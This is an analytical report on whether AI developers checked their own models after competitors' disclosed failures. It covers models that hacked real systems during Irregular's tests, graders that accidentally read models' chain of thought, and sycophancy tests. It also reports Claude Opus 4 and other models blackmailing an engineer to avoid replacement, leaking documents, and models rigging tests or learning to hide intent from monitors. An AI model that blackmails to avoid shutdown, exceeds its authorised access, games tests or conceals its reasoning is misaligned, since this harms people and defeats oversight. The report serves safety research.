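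Willison criticised the timing, writing that Google had known in July and had chosen not to disclose the incidents until the Journal contacted it. OpenAI had applied a lower threshold for disclosure in its August 4 post, which described two unauthorised actions by GPT-5.6 Sol during the UK institute's tests. In one, the model put a server carrying attack code within reach of the public internet, but the set-up never worked and OpenAI knew of no resulting harm. However, OpenAI had less choice about disclosing because the institute published its own report the same day.

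Google's judgement of the model also relies on only three incidents. A model that stopped only half the time would still stop in all three about one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Google could re-run Gemini many times from the point where it stopped, as Anthropic did with its research model, but it doesn't mention doing so in its public statements.

Until September 18, Google was publicly silent about incidents that it knew about and had already dealt with, having decided that they fell below its own threshold for publication. Its public record therefore looked the same as that of a company that had never had an incident, or had never looked for one. After Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all come forward, an outsider could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that Google had nothing to report.

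### Whether Meta or Google searched their own logs

The public record shows that Anthropic looked for a competitor's problem in its own tests and found it, but it doesn't show that Meta or Google did the same. If Irregular notified both companies, as its spokesperson's statement implies, they could have learned everything they confirmed without searching any logs. OpenAI, for example, wrote that Irregular had told it about the incident, and it relied on Irregular's investigation for part of its description of what the model did.

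Both companies' statements suggest some further work. A Meta spokesperson told Osmonbekov that the company was investigating and would publish "a full retrospective" once it had all the facts. That investigation might include a search for similar cases, or it might only involve reading the transcript of one run. Google's explanation that Gemini stopped because it recognised real companies implies that somebody had examined those three runs. Neither company has described searching other runs or testing its model again, and the changes Adkins mentioned were to Irregular's procedures.

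The evidence that Google and Meta did not search is just as weak. They may not have had all the records they needed, because Irregular was running the tests. In its post, Irregular recommended that companies agree in advance on how to share transcripts, which suggests that it did not routinely hand them over. Anthropic did have transcripts of its models' runs, so practice may have varied between clients. If Google or Meta lacked theirs, even a careful search of internal logs might have found nothing before Irregular contacted them.

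Meta's retrospective could settle this, particularly if it states how many runs the company examined and whether it looked beyond Irregular's tests. In mid-September, The Straits Times was still relying on what Meta had said in August.

For both companies, the answer to all four questions about a peer response is therefore *not shown*:

1. **Trigger.** Meta compared its incident with those at other companies but did not say that they had prompted it to check anything. Google named no competitor's failure as a reason for any check.
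2. **What they checked.** Neither company has specified any models or logs beyond the incidents themselves.
3. **What they found.** The incidents are well established, but there is no evidence that either company discovered them through a check of its own.
4. **Outside confirmation.** Irregular confirmed that the incidents happened and had the same cause. It ran the tests and has a commercial interest in how people see them, and it has not confirmed a search or re-test by either developer.

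Google has dealt with a problem internally and published nothing, so it could have carried out a large search the same way.

### How many developers had incidents

Irregular has not given a total. According to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, a reporter asked in early August whether the publicly known companies were the only ones with the problem. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that they could not go into details. Irregular did not answer a follow-up question about whether it was looking for more incidents. Its August 14 post referred to "a few of our customers". In September it confirmed that Google's incidents belonged with the others, but again gave no number.

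The August post was misleading on this point. Irregular wrote at the top that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had commented by then, so a reader would have taken those three to be the full list. Google had said nothing, although by Irregular's later account it had known for about two weeks. Further down, Irregular wrote that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures, which turned out to be accurate. OpenAI had also written on August 4 that Irregular had told it of related incidents at "other labs". Only Anthropic had gone public at that time, so the plural suggested another developer, which could have been Meta, Google or both.

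Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that no outside reader could prove anything in Irregular's post false. Five weeks later, the Journal's story disproved the claim about "all relevant customers", but it used information from outside the post. Woodward's complaint therefore still holds for anyone who had only the post.

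Woodward also objected to how Irregular counted the incidents. The company argued that the developers' disclosures all concerned one underlying issue and so were "not materially separate incidents". Woodward replied that a shared root cause does not make several incidents one. The developers' own counts add up to nine: four at Anthropic, three at Google and one each at OpenAI and Meta. The models may have broken into fewer than nine organisations, because Irregular wrote that different models had attacked the same domain.

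Only three developers had disclosed a breach of this kind in Irregular's tests. Sabin made the list sound nearly complete by describing Google as one of the only AI labs that had not yet disclosed one. Several other large developers are missing from the coverage, and a company might have no check on record for different reasons, which are worth separating.

| Status | What it means | Who it describes here |
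|---|---|---|
| Said it checked | The company described a search or test of its own | Anthropic; OpenAI, for activity similar to its Hugging Face incident |
| Confirmed an incident only | The company acknowledged what happened but described no wider search | Meta, Google |
| Declined to comment | A reporter asked, and the company would not answer | Irregular, about its other clients |
| Was not asked, as far as is known | The coverage mentions no question to the company | xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI |
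| Nothing found | A search of the company's own publications and its staff's statements turned up no check | No company here |

The Reuters, Axios and The Record stories about Irregular's tests do not mention any questions to xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, the French developer Mistral or the leading Chinese developers, three of which are named in the table. This does not show that these companies made no check or refused to answer. Even the more modest label "nothing found" would require a search of each company's announcements, system cards and staff statements, in Chinese as well as English.

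It isn't clear which of these developers were Irregular's clients, and a client's models could have avoided an incident by luck. If a developer's models had incidents at the rate Anthropic found, the chance of at least one in 5,000 runs would be only about one in five. This estimate is rough because the risk depended heavily on which tests a client had ordered. Irregular could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many clients' models took the test with the real company's name, and how many of those models then attacked a real system.

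## Two developers report the same training error in spring 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an error had let the code that scores its models during training read the models' reasoning, which the company tries to prevent. On May 7, OpenAI disclosed nearly the same error in several of its own models. OpenAI may have looked for the error because of Anthropic's report, but the public record doesn't show that it did, and some evidence suggests it didn't.

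### Why developers keep graders away from a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer (Anthropic, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, 2025). Safety researchers read it for signs that a model is cheating or trying to deceive someone. OpenAI uses automated monitors to do the same for its most advanced models and for the AI agents it runs internally.

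The danger arises in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is called an episode, and the grader may be ordinary code or another language model. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that it can't fix a bug and will rig the test instead, and then does so. A grader that sees only the finished work may be fooled, but one that also reads the reasoning will probably give a low score. After many such low scores, the model might stop cheating, or it might only stop writing about it, in which case the cheating would continue and monitors would no longer find evidence of it in the reasoning.

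*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* reports that models in some earlier studies learned to hide their reasoning, while in others the reasoning stayed readable despite similar pressure. Letting a grader see the reasoning is therefore a risk, and developers have to measure the damage case by case.

Anthropic and OpenAI both had policies against training on the chain of thought. On December 5, 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued to avoid this. Both companies broke their policies by accident, so a stated policy is good evidence of what a developer intends but much weaker evidence of what happens in its training runs.

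### What each company reported

| | Anthropic, April 7 | OpenAI, May 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Models affected | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Thinking; GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.4 Instant; GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini |
| Share of training episodes | About 8% for Mythos Preview | 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| What could read the reasoning | Scoring code, sometimes including AI graders | AI graders |
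| How the company found the error | Not explained | A new automated detection system |
| Effect on the models | Uncertain | No clear loss of monitorability |

*Monitorability* here means how well an observer can detect what a model is doing, in this case by reading its chain of thought.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) traces the error to three kinds of training task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, criticised Anthropic that month in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. One commenter doubted that the error mattered, because a grader checking whether a task is finished has no use for the reasoning. A second commenter replied that a grader could easily mark a model down for announcing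 that it meant to cheat. Anthropic's update gives the second commenter some support, because the scoring code sometimes included preference models, which are AI models trained to judge how good a response is.

Anthropic did not know whether the error had changed how Mythos Preview reasons. In one test, the model must complete a secret side task without revealing it. Among runs with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic called a modest but notable change in the model's control over its reasoning. The error is a poor explanation for the rise because Opus 4.6 was trained with it too. Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors.

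The date of OpenAI's post comes from *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a news item on the community site Skool. OpenAI reported that a newer model, GPT-5.5, did not have the error.

### Did Anthropic's disclosure prompt OpenAI's check?

It is easy to argue that the two disclosures are connected. They described the same fault and came thirty days apart, and someone at OpenAI very likely read Anthropic's report. An initial check would also have taken little work. Redwood Research guessed that Anthropic could have noticed its own error with a few hours of one person's work. A developer that saw a competitor make this mistake would have had good reason to check for it.

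OpenAI instead credits the new detection system. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI built the system to detect this kind of training and then used it to scan earlier runs. OpenAI might well have built it even if Anthropic had published nothing, because it relied on reading chains of thought to catch misbehaviour and its own research had shown that grading them could teach a model to hide its intentions.

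OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the date when it began work on the system, which is the most useful missing fact. Two details suggest that it started before April 7. First, a start on that date would have left thirty days to build a detector, scan old runs, retrain GPT-5.4 Instant to measure the error's effect, write up the results and give Redwood an early draft of the post to review. That is possible for a company of OpenAI's size, but it would have been quick work. Second, the error didn't affect GPT-5.5. If the detector was the reason, OpenAI must have had it before that model's training ended, but GPT-5.5 may instead have had different graders.

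Even an early start by OpenAI wouldn't rule out Anthropic's influence, because Anthropic had reported problems of this kind before April. The system card for Opus 4.6 described a separate error that exposed the reasoning in far fewer episodes, and a risk report on Opus 4 described an exposure that Redwood attributed to unclear priorities. Either document could have prompted someone at OpenAI to check for similar errors.

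Anthropic's report may have influenced what OpenAI published but not what it checked. OpenAI could have found the error by itself, perhaps before April, and felt more comfortable disclosing it once a competitor had done so. Publication dates can't distinguish this from a check prompted by Anthropic's report, since they show only when each company told the public.

The two companies may instead have had the same problem for the same reason. Redwood speculated that Anthropic's error arose because many groups were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for keeping the model's reasoning out of every grader's input. Any large developer could be organised that way. If two of them started paying closer attention to chains of thought at around the same time, they would find similar errors at around the same time.

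Anthropic had known about the error since at least April 7, so it needed no prompting from OpenAI to reduce it in a later model. Commenters on Redwood's critique noted that the error had also affected 7.8% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.7, but far fewer for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 is dated May 28, three weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, so the dates alone could wrongly suggest that the disclosure prompted the reduction.

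No reliable source states what prompted OpenAI's scan, so the answer to the first of the four questions is *not shown*. Redwood's review is the most likely place to find an explanation, because its author discussed the work in detail with OpenAI staff. It mentions Anthropic's error next to its account of OpenAI's discovery, but only as context. This is only slight evidence against a connection, since the review was about whether the error had done damage, and OpenAI's staff had no particular reason to mention where the idea for the detector came from.

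The next two answers are *shown*, because OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs and named the models in which it found the error. Outside confirmation is *not shown*. Redwood examined OpenAI's reasoning closely, but it worked from the draft and conversations with staff and did not independently scan the training runs.

### How Redwood Research misjudged OpenAI

Redwood published its critique of Anthropic in April, before OpenAI's disclosure. Near the end, Redwood praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" at keeping its models' chains of thought free of this kind of pressure. By then, OpenAI had released several models with the error.

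Redwood Research gave two reasons for the praise. OpenAI's models seemed to describe their intent to misbehave quite readily, as in published excerpts from the reasoning of o3, a 2025 model. Redwood had also heard that some people at OpenAI were working hard to keep training from acting on the chain of thought.

Redwood's researchers relied on reasonable evidence. A model that has learned to hide its intentions is unlikely to state them openly, so candid reasoning is evidence against heavy training pressure. The reports of staff effort were consistent with OpenAI's stated policy, and Redwood's researchers were better placed than most outsiders to hear them. They also acknowledged that they were guessing by writing "seemingly".

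But the excerpts came from o3, which is not on OpenAI's list of affected models, so they were little evidence of whether later training runs had gone to plan. Even candid excerpts from GPT-5.4 Thinking would not have shown this. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in the affected models, so their reasoning probably looked much the same as it would have without the error. The hearsay was only about effort, which had not prevented the error at OpenAI.

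Redwood's comparison depended on OpenAI's silence, though Redwood didn't cite that silence as evidence. Anthropic, which had published its error, came off worse than OpenAI, which had not published its own. Redwood thanked Anthropic for its openness but put "inadequate processes" in the title. OpenAI received the praise because nobody outside the company knew that its processes had failed in a similar way.

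Google's silence that summer was deliberate, but OpenAI's in April may have had a different cause. OpenAI may not have found its error yet, or it may still have been investigating it.

### What readers can conclude about the damage

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. It estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying these models that news of the error would otherwise have caused.

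OpenAI's main evidence had been that letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores they gave, and that the models' results on a set of monitorability tests stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. When OpenAI reran GPT-5.4 Instant, the error made no visible difference to those test results either. OpenAI did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood then described how both findings could be true while something important had still gone wrong. Suppose the grader affects 1.5% of episodes, the model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of those, and the grader marks it down only when it does. That comes to 15 in every million episodes (0.015 × 0.001). Redwood's text gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic mistake. Either number is too small for OpenAI's measurements to detect, but frontier training runs are so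 large that the model might still learn to stop mentioning those goals. Redwood put the chance that the training error had suppressed such evidence at perhaps 3%.

OpenAI had also cited experiments in which grading the chain of thought did not change various properties of it. All but one of these experiments graded more samples than the training of any affected model had. Redwood found this compelling for the properties tested, but objected that rare admissions of bad intent might disappear much faster than those properties would change. Estimating the risk would require knowing the total amount of reinforcement learning, which OpenAI keeps private for commercial reasons.

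Redwood considered how convincing OpenAI's post would be to readers with three different levels of trust in the company. Readers who assume that the missing details would support OpenAI will find its conclusion very reasonable. Readers who count only the evidence OpenAI presented will find the conclusion somewhat weaker, because in several places staff state that something is fine without showing why. Redwood's own assessment was closest to this second view. Readers who suspect that OpenAI chose what to report in order to reassure people will find the post "absolutely not convincing", in Redwood's words.

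However, even fully trusting OpenAI's account of the detector doesn't settle the question of cause, because OpenAI gave no date for when work on it began and no reason to connect it with Anthropic.

Redwood's involvement improved the public record, as METR's did in Anthropic's case later that year. OpenAI's draft lacked information that Redwood's reviewer needed to judge the key claims, and OpenAI added answers to the most important questions.

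### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Redwood's two posts compare only Anthropic and OpenAI. A brief web search found no statement from Google DeepMind about whether its graders have ever read its models' reasoning by mistake, but the label "nothing found" would require a thorough search of the company's system cards and staff statements. Calling xAI or Meta silent on this error would require the same kind of search.

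Any of them could have checked for the error after April 7. Redwood suggested one method, which is to take 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received and check them for reasoning text. If an error affected 8% of episodes, this check would have an over 99.9% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰). The chance falls to about 78% at the 1.5% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 Thinking, assuming that share applied to all of training, which Redwood could not tell. The earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so a check of this size would miss it about 99 times in 100.

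A thorough check that found no error would not settle whether outsiders can rely on the model's reasoning. Redwood pointed out that a model trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit its bad habits, and that training on final answers can also change how a model reasons. Redwood thought both effects could easily matter more than OpenAI's small amount of accidental grading. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can both make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. They expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent.

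## Comparing system cards and changelogs before and after OpenAI's 2025 sycophancy rollback

When a developer doesn't explain why it ran a test, researchers often compare what it published before a competitor's failure with what it published afterwards. If a topic is missing from the earlier documents and prominent in the later ones, the failure may be the reason. This method takes little effort and requires only public records, but researchers can easily infer a response where there was none.

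OpenAI's rollback in spring 2025 is a convenient case for this comparison because the dates are exact and the fault has a distinctive name. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. This fault is called *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval.

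OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) that none of its pre-release tests had tracked sycophancy. One likely cause of the model's sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Other developers also train on human feedback, so they had good reason to wonder whether their own models had the same problem.

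### The cards closest to the rollback

Five documents are close enough in time and detail to compare. Anthropic published the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* in February 2025 and the card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May. Google published two versions of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated April 16 and May 9. xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) in August.

| Card | Names sycophancy | Describes a test | Gives a number | Mentions the rollback |
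|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February) | Yes | Yes | 0.01% | Too early |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May) | Yes | Yes, several | 0.03%, plus charts | Not in its sycophancy section |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (April 16) | No | No | No | Too early |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 9) | No | No | No | No |
| xAI, Grok 4 (August 20) | Yes | Yes | 0.07 | No |

xAI has no "before" row because it does not appear to have published a card for Grok 3, its previous model. It also released Grok 4 without one, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that July. A before-and-after comparison is therefore impossible for xAI, and its August card can only show what the company was testing by then.

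The tests behind Anthropic's two rows are very different, although the rows look almost the same. In February, Anthropic had another model read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in 9,833 conversations and look for signs that it was seeking approval at the expense of a good answer. It found them in 0.01%, or about one conversation. The rate for Opus 4 was 0.03%, or about three conversations if the sample was the same size, which is too few to show that anything had changed. This method also misses a model that flatters the user without mentioning that aim in its reasoning.

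In May, Anthropic also tested the replies themselves. An automated auditor presented the model with a controversial view and asked for its opinion, then rewound the conversation and presented the opposite view to see whether the answer changed. Some of the simulated users were manic or delusional. In a separate set of conversations, in several languages, simulated users claimed supernatural abilities or promoted conspiracy theories. Claude usually pushed back but sometimes gave in when the user insisted.

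Between the two cards, Anthropic began reporting tests of replies to delusional users, which is close to what had gone wrong with GPT-4o. Searching for the word "sycophancy" would not reveal this change, because the word appears in both cards. In February, Anthropic also used "sycophancy" as the label for one kind of hint in a different experiment on honest reasoning, which measured whether the model admitted that someone's suggestion had swayed its answer. A model could do well on that experiment while giving in to every suggestion.

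xAI's test has the right name but measures something narrower than the fault in GPT-4o. xAI used a published Anthropic test in which the user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. The score is the average relative change in accuracy. If a model normally answered 80% of questions correctly and the suggestions cut that to 74.4%, its score would be 0.07, the same as Grok 4's. A model could call every question brilliant and still get a perfect score, provided that it kept its facts straight. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, had called the update "overly flattering or agreeable", and xAI's test covers only some of the agreeableness.

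Neither version of Google's card mentions sycophancy, though the card grew from 7 pages to 17. Both versions have a row for "tone", which measures the tone of Gemini's refusals, not flattery. Google said those refusals could sound "preachy".

The Google cards also show why researchers should check that a test stayed the same before comparing scores. In April, Google reported that its March model broke the rules for text 3.6 percentage points less often than an older Gemini model. The March model had not changed by May, but Google had revised its tests, and the updated card put the improvement at 7.0 points. The reported improvement in following instructions fell from 12.6 points to 4.3.

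### Why later cards add little

When a system card appears longer after the rollback, the developer has had more time to respond, but any change in its testing is also more likely to have other causes. Anthropic's next card, the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, appeared in August 2025. It covers an upgrade small enough that Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks didn't require new tests, so it is weak evidence of whether the company had changed its usual practice.

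In June, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model family, announced a dramatic improvement in "general tone". According to *Gemini 2.5 Pro From 0506 to 0605*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, Google was also extending its automated search for faults to cover tone, helpfulness and neutrality. That search might include flattery. But Google had been trying to make Gemini less preachy since before the rollback, which would explain its interest in tone as well as the rollback would.

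xAI published xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November, again with a sycophancy score. Gizmodo reported the figures as 0.19 for the version that reasons before answering and 0.23 for the one that doesn't, compared with 0.07 for the previous model. If xAI ran the test the same way each time, Grok had become about three times as easy to sway within three months. xAI released it anyway, so adding a test did not mean that a worse score would block a release. The 2026 xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* still has a sycophancy section, so the test seems to have become routine.

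Meta is the hardest of the four to classify. Its recent documents include the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers the model's "behavioral profile"; the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, dated July 9, 2026; and the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which is mainly about weapons, hacking and loss of control. All three describe models that Meta released in 2026, so even a thorough sycophancy test in one of them would be little evidence of whether Meta checked the models it was offering in April 2025.

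### What else could explain the new tests

Sycophancy was an established research subject well before the rollback. Anthropic published a paper on it by Sharma and colleagues in 2023, and both Anthropic and xAI took tests from that paper. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 behaved much like earlier Claude models on these tests, so it must have had results for those models and may have been running the tests for some time without publishing the scores.

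However, a company can study a fault without testing its products for it. OpenAI had research under way on related problems, had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and had published guidelines that discouraged it, but none of this had led to a pre-release test for sycophancy. Anthropic could have had the same gap, in which case the rollback might have prompted it to make a research test routine.

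Preparation time is another difficulty. The rollback began on April 28 and Willison (2025) linked to Anthropic's card on May 25, so the company had at most 27 days before publication, which is little time to build a test programme. Anthropic tested many versions of the models during training and probably planned most of that work before the rollback. But the auditor is an AI agent, and adding a delusional user to its existing scenarios may take little more than a new written instruction, which 27 days would easily allow.

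Because of the same delay, the lack of any mention of a new check in Google's May card doesn't show whether Google ran one. The card is dated 11 days after the rollback began and covers a model labelled May 6. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported that Google's previous card came out three weeks after the model it covered, and that card listed results from March. A check that Google started on April 29 could easily have finished too late for the May card.

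In July 2025, xAI's Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, blamed this on the model being "too eager to please", which is a fair description of sycophancy. The episode came about six weeks before xAI's card, and OpenAI's rollback came almost four months before it. If either event prompted xAI's test, Grok's failure is the more likely one.

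A developer might also publish sycophancy results for commercial reasons, since customers were paying attention to flattery after the rollback and a low score could be advertised. A company that had always run the test might then have started to report it. The published results don't read much like advertising, though. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes validated problematic claims and gave warmer feedback on work the user claimed to have written, and xAI published scores that had got worse.

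### Separating a specific response from general growth

Willison noted that Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models has 120 pages, nearly three times as many as the previous card. Almost any topic will get more space in a document that much longer. Researchers can correct for this with a method economists call *difference in differences*. They choose a comparison topic that the competitor's failure should not have affected and measure how much its coverage grew over the same period. That growth estimates how much coverage of sycophancy would have grown anyway, and only growth beyond it counts as a possible response.

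Approximate page counts from the two Anthropic cards show how this works:

| Topic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet card | Claude 4 card |
|---|---|---|
| Whole card | Just over 40 pages | 120 pages |
| Sycophancy | A few lines | Just over a page |
| Child safety | Half a page | About a page |
| Reward hacking | One page | 13 pages |
| Situational awareness | No section | More than a page |

The evidence for a specific response to the rollback depends heavily on which topic sycophancy is compared with. Coverage of child safety roughly doubled, so coverage of sycophancy seems to have grown unusually fast, which would support a specific response. But coverage of reward hacking, or gaming the way a task is scored, grew from one page to 13 for reasons unrelated to OpenAI's rollback, which makes the growth in sycophancy coverage look small.

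Neither is an ideal comparison. Child safety tests were already an established part of Anthropic's cards. Anthropic also had its own good reason to say more about reward hacking next time, because it had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test results.

Situational awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, is a better comparison for sycophancy. It had no section in February, no prominent competitor's failure explains its appearance in May, and it gained slightly more space than sycophancy did. Both topics are part of what Anthropic called its first detailed alignment assessment, a new section of about 30 pages that also covers blackmail, sabotage and bias in favour of AI. An assessment this broad would probably have included sycophancy even if OpenAI had not rolled back its update.

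The page counts therefore give no sign of a specific response, but they can't rule one out, because they don't measure what the tests contain. Anthropic could have added the delusional users to its tests because of GPT-4o and still have written a section of ordinary length.

A stronger study would use several comparison topics and choose them before opening the later cards, since a researcher who chooses afterwards can pick topics that support either conclusion. It would count the tests in each section as well as the pages. With more developers, it could look for a common pattern, such as several companies adding sycophancy tests within a few months while their coverage of comparable topics stayed the same. The 2025 records are too limited for that, because only Anthropic and Google have usable cards from both before and after the rollback, and Google's second card came too soon after it.

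### Release notes and system prompts

A *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. Editing it is the fastest way to change how the model behaves. OpenAI edited ChatGPT's prompt late on Sunday, April 27, the night before it began the full rollback, and this removed much of the flattery. A competitor that found the same fault might well have edited its own prompt first too, weeks before it published another system card.

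Anthropic publishes most of the system prompts for its chat models in its release notes, as Simon Willison explains in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025). The Claude 4 prompt, which appeared within a month of the rollback, reportedly told Claude not to open a reply by praising the user's question. If so, it addressed the habit that people had mocked in GPT-4o.

Even an exact match in wording would show only that Anthropic made a fix, not that a test prompted it. Anthropic could have added the instruction after a test, after complaints about Claude, or because someone there read the news about ChatGPT and thought the instruction was sensible. Researchers would also have to read the prompts for earlier Claude models, since a similar line in one of them would mean the idea was older than the rollback.

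xAI keeps its prompts in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code. This is potentially a better record than release notes, because GitHub normally preserves a dated history of every edit. A new instruction against flattery in the first days of May 2025 would be suggestive, although the date would show when xAI published the change and not necessarily when it made it.

xAI credited a system prompt with reducing Grok 4's sycophancy, but the repository may not include the relevant instruction. Grok 4's sycophancy score is for the version that businesses use through the API, while the published prompts are for xAI's consumer products.

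Ordinary release notes are less reliable than either. OpenAI didn't proactively announce the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had not contained enough information. A competitor making a small correction to its own model would have had even less reason to describe the change.

System cards can have changelogs too. Anthropic revised the Claude 4 card in July and September 2025, and the September revision corrected figures from a test of whether Claude cheats on impossible programming tasks. Anthropic had published the right figures four weeks earlier, in the card for Opus 4.1. A researcher who saved only the first version would still have the wrong figures, and one who downloaded only the latest might assume Anthropic knew in May something that it added later.

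### What staff say informally

Employees of AI companies often comment on a competitor's troubles within hours, long before their own company could publish a system card. Depending on what the employee claims, such a comment could be evidence that the competitor's failure prompted a re-test.

If an engineer wrote that the team had tested its current model for sycophancy that week because of GPT-4o, the statement would be direct evidence of a re-test and the reason for it, even without a number. A statement that the company had tested for sycophancy for years would be evidence of an existing test, and slight evidence against a new one, because staff who trust an old test may see no need for another. A statement only that the company's model didn't flatter people would be an opinion.

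Opinions from people who know a model well still have some value. Before the April release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the new GPT-4o was slightly off, and they were right, even though the formal tests and a trial with users looked good. But they were advising their own company in private, whereas an employee who publicly praises their company's product during a rival's embarrassment has an obvious motive to promote it.

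Musk explained his own company's failure by saying Grok had been "too eager to please." He promised a fix but gave no test result, so his remark belongs in none of these groups. It does show that xAI's leadership had sycophancy in mind before the August card. Gizmodo asked xAI about Grok 4.1 in November and received only an automatic reply.

Staff statements are also hard to search for. Employees make them in replies, on podcasts and in posts they later delete, and may call the fault "flattery" or "glazing" rather than "sycophancy". Finding no such statement is therefore much weaker evidence than finding no sycophancy test in a system card, which a researcher can read in full.

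### The four questions for each developer

| Question | Anthropic | Google | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a trigger stated? | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| What did it check? | Shown: the new Claude 4 models | Not shown | Shown: the API version of Grok 4 | Not shown |
| What did it find? | Shown: little sycophancy, with some exceptions | Not shown | Shown: a score of 0.07 | Not shown |
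| Has anyone outside confirmed it? | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

The "shown" answers concern new models, not the ones customers were using when OpenAI withdrew its update. Anthropic came closer to re-testing those, because it compared Opus 4 with earlier models, but it didn't date the earlier results. Later in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in a joint evaluation, which is a different kind of evidence from a company's own system card.

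It is plausible that Anthropic was responding to OpenAI's failure, mainly because its new tests include delusional users and because of the reported instruction about praise. The case that xAI did so is weaker because of the MechaHitler episode. Google's May card came out too early to be evidence that the company did not check its models, and the emphasis on tone in June is too vague to suggest that it did. Meta's grades are based on documents published too late to establish what it did in 2025.

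## When one organisation tests every developer's models

A researcher who can't find out whether a developer checked its models can sometimes test the models instead. Most large developers sell access to their models, so one organisation can run the same test on all of them and publish the results side by side. Such a test can show whether a model has a fault, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the developer looked for the fault or did anything about it.

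### Anthropic's blackmail scenarios

In May 2025, Anthropic reported in its Claude 4 system card that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a test (quoted in Willison, *Agentic Misalignment*). Claude had access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. In June, Anthropic published a study, also called *Agentic Misalignment*, that tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. Anthropic stressed that the problem was not unique to Claude.

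For the other developers, the system card was a report that a competitor's model had failed. The study then gave some of them results for their own models before they had run the test themselves. Anthropic also released the study's code, so any of them could repeat the test with little effort.

The code covers two situations besides blackmail. In one, the model can leak confidential documents. In the other, the executive who ordered the model's shutdown is trapped in an overheating server room, and the model can cancel the automatic call to emergency services.

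Opus 4 blackmailed in 96% of runs. The news story *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail* gives lower rates for two OpenAI models, 9% for o3 and 1% for o4-mini, but Anthropic had adapted the scenario for them. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick blackmailed 12% of the time, but only after Anthropic adapted the scenario for it too. These three rates therefore don't come from quite the same test as Opus 4's.

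Anthropic was trying to provoke blackmail. Opus 4's 96% rate shows that it would blackmail someone in one contrived situation, but not how often a real user would create a similar one. A low blackmail rate can also mislead. When outside researchers later ran the scenarios on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small Chinese model, it never blackmailed anyone but leaked documents in 49% of runs.

### The joint evaluation of August 2025

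That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in four areas: handling conflicting instructions, resisting attempts to get around safeguards, making things up, and scheming. Anthropic looked for sycophancy, self-preservation and help with misuse, among other problems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

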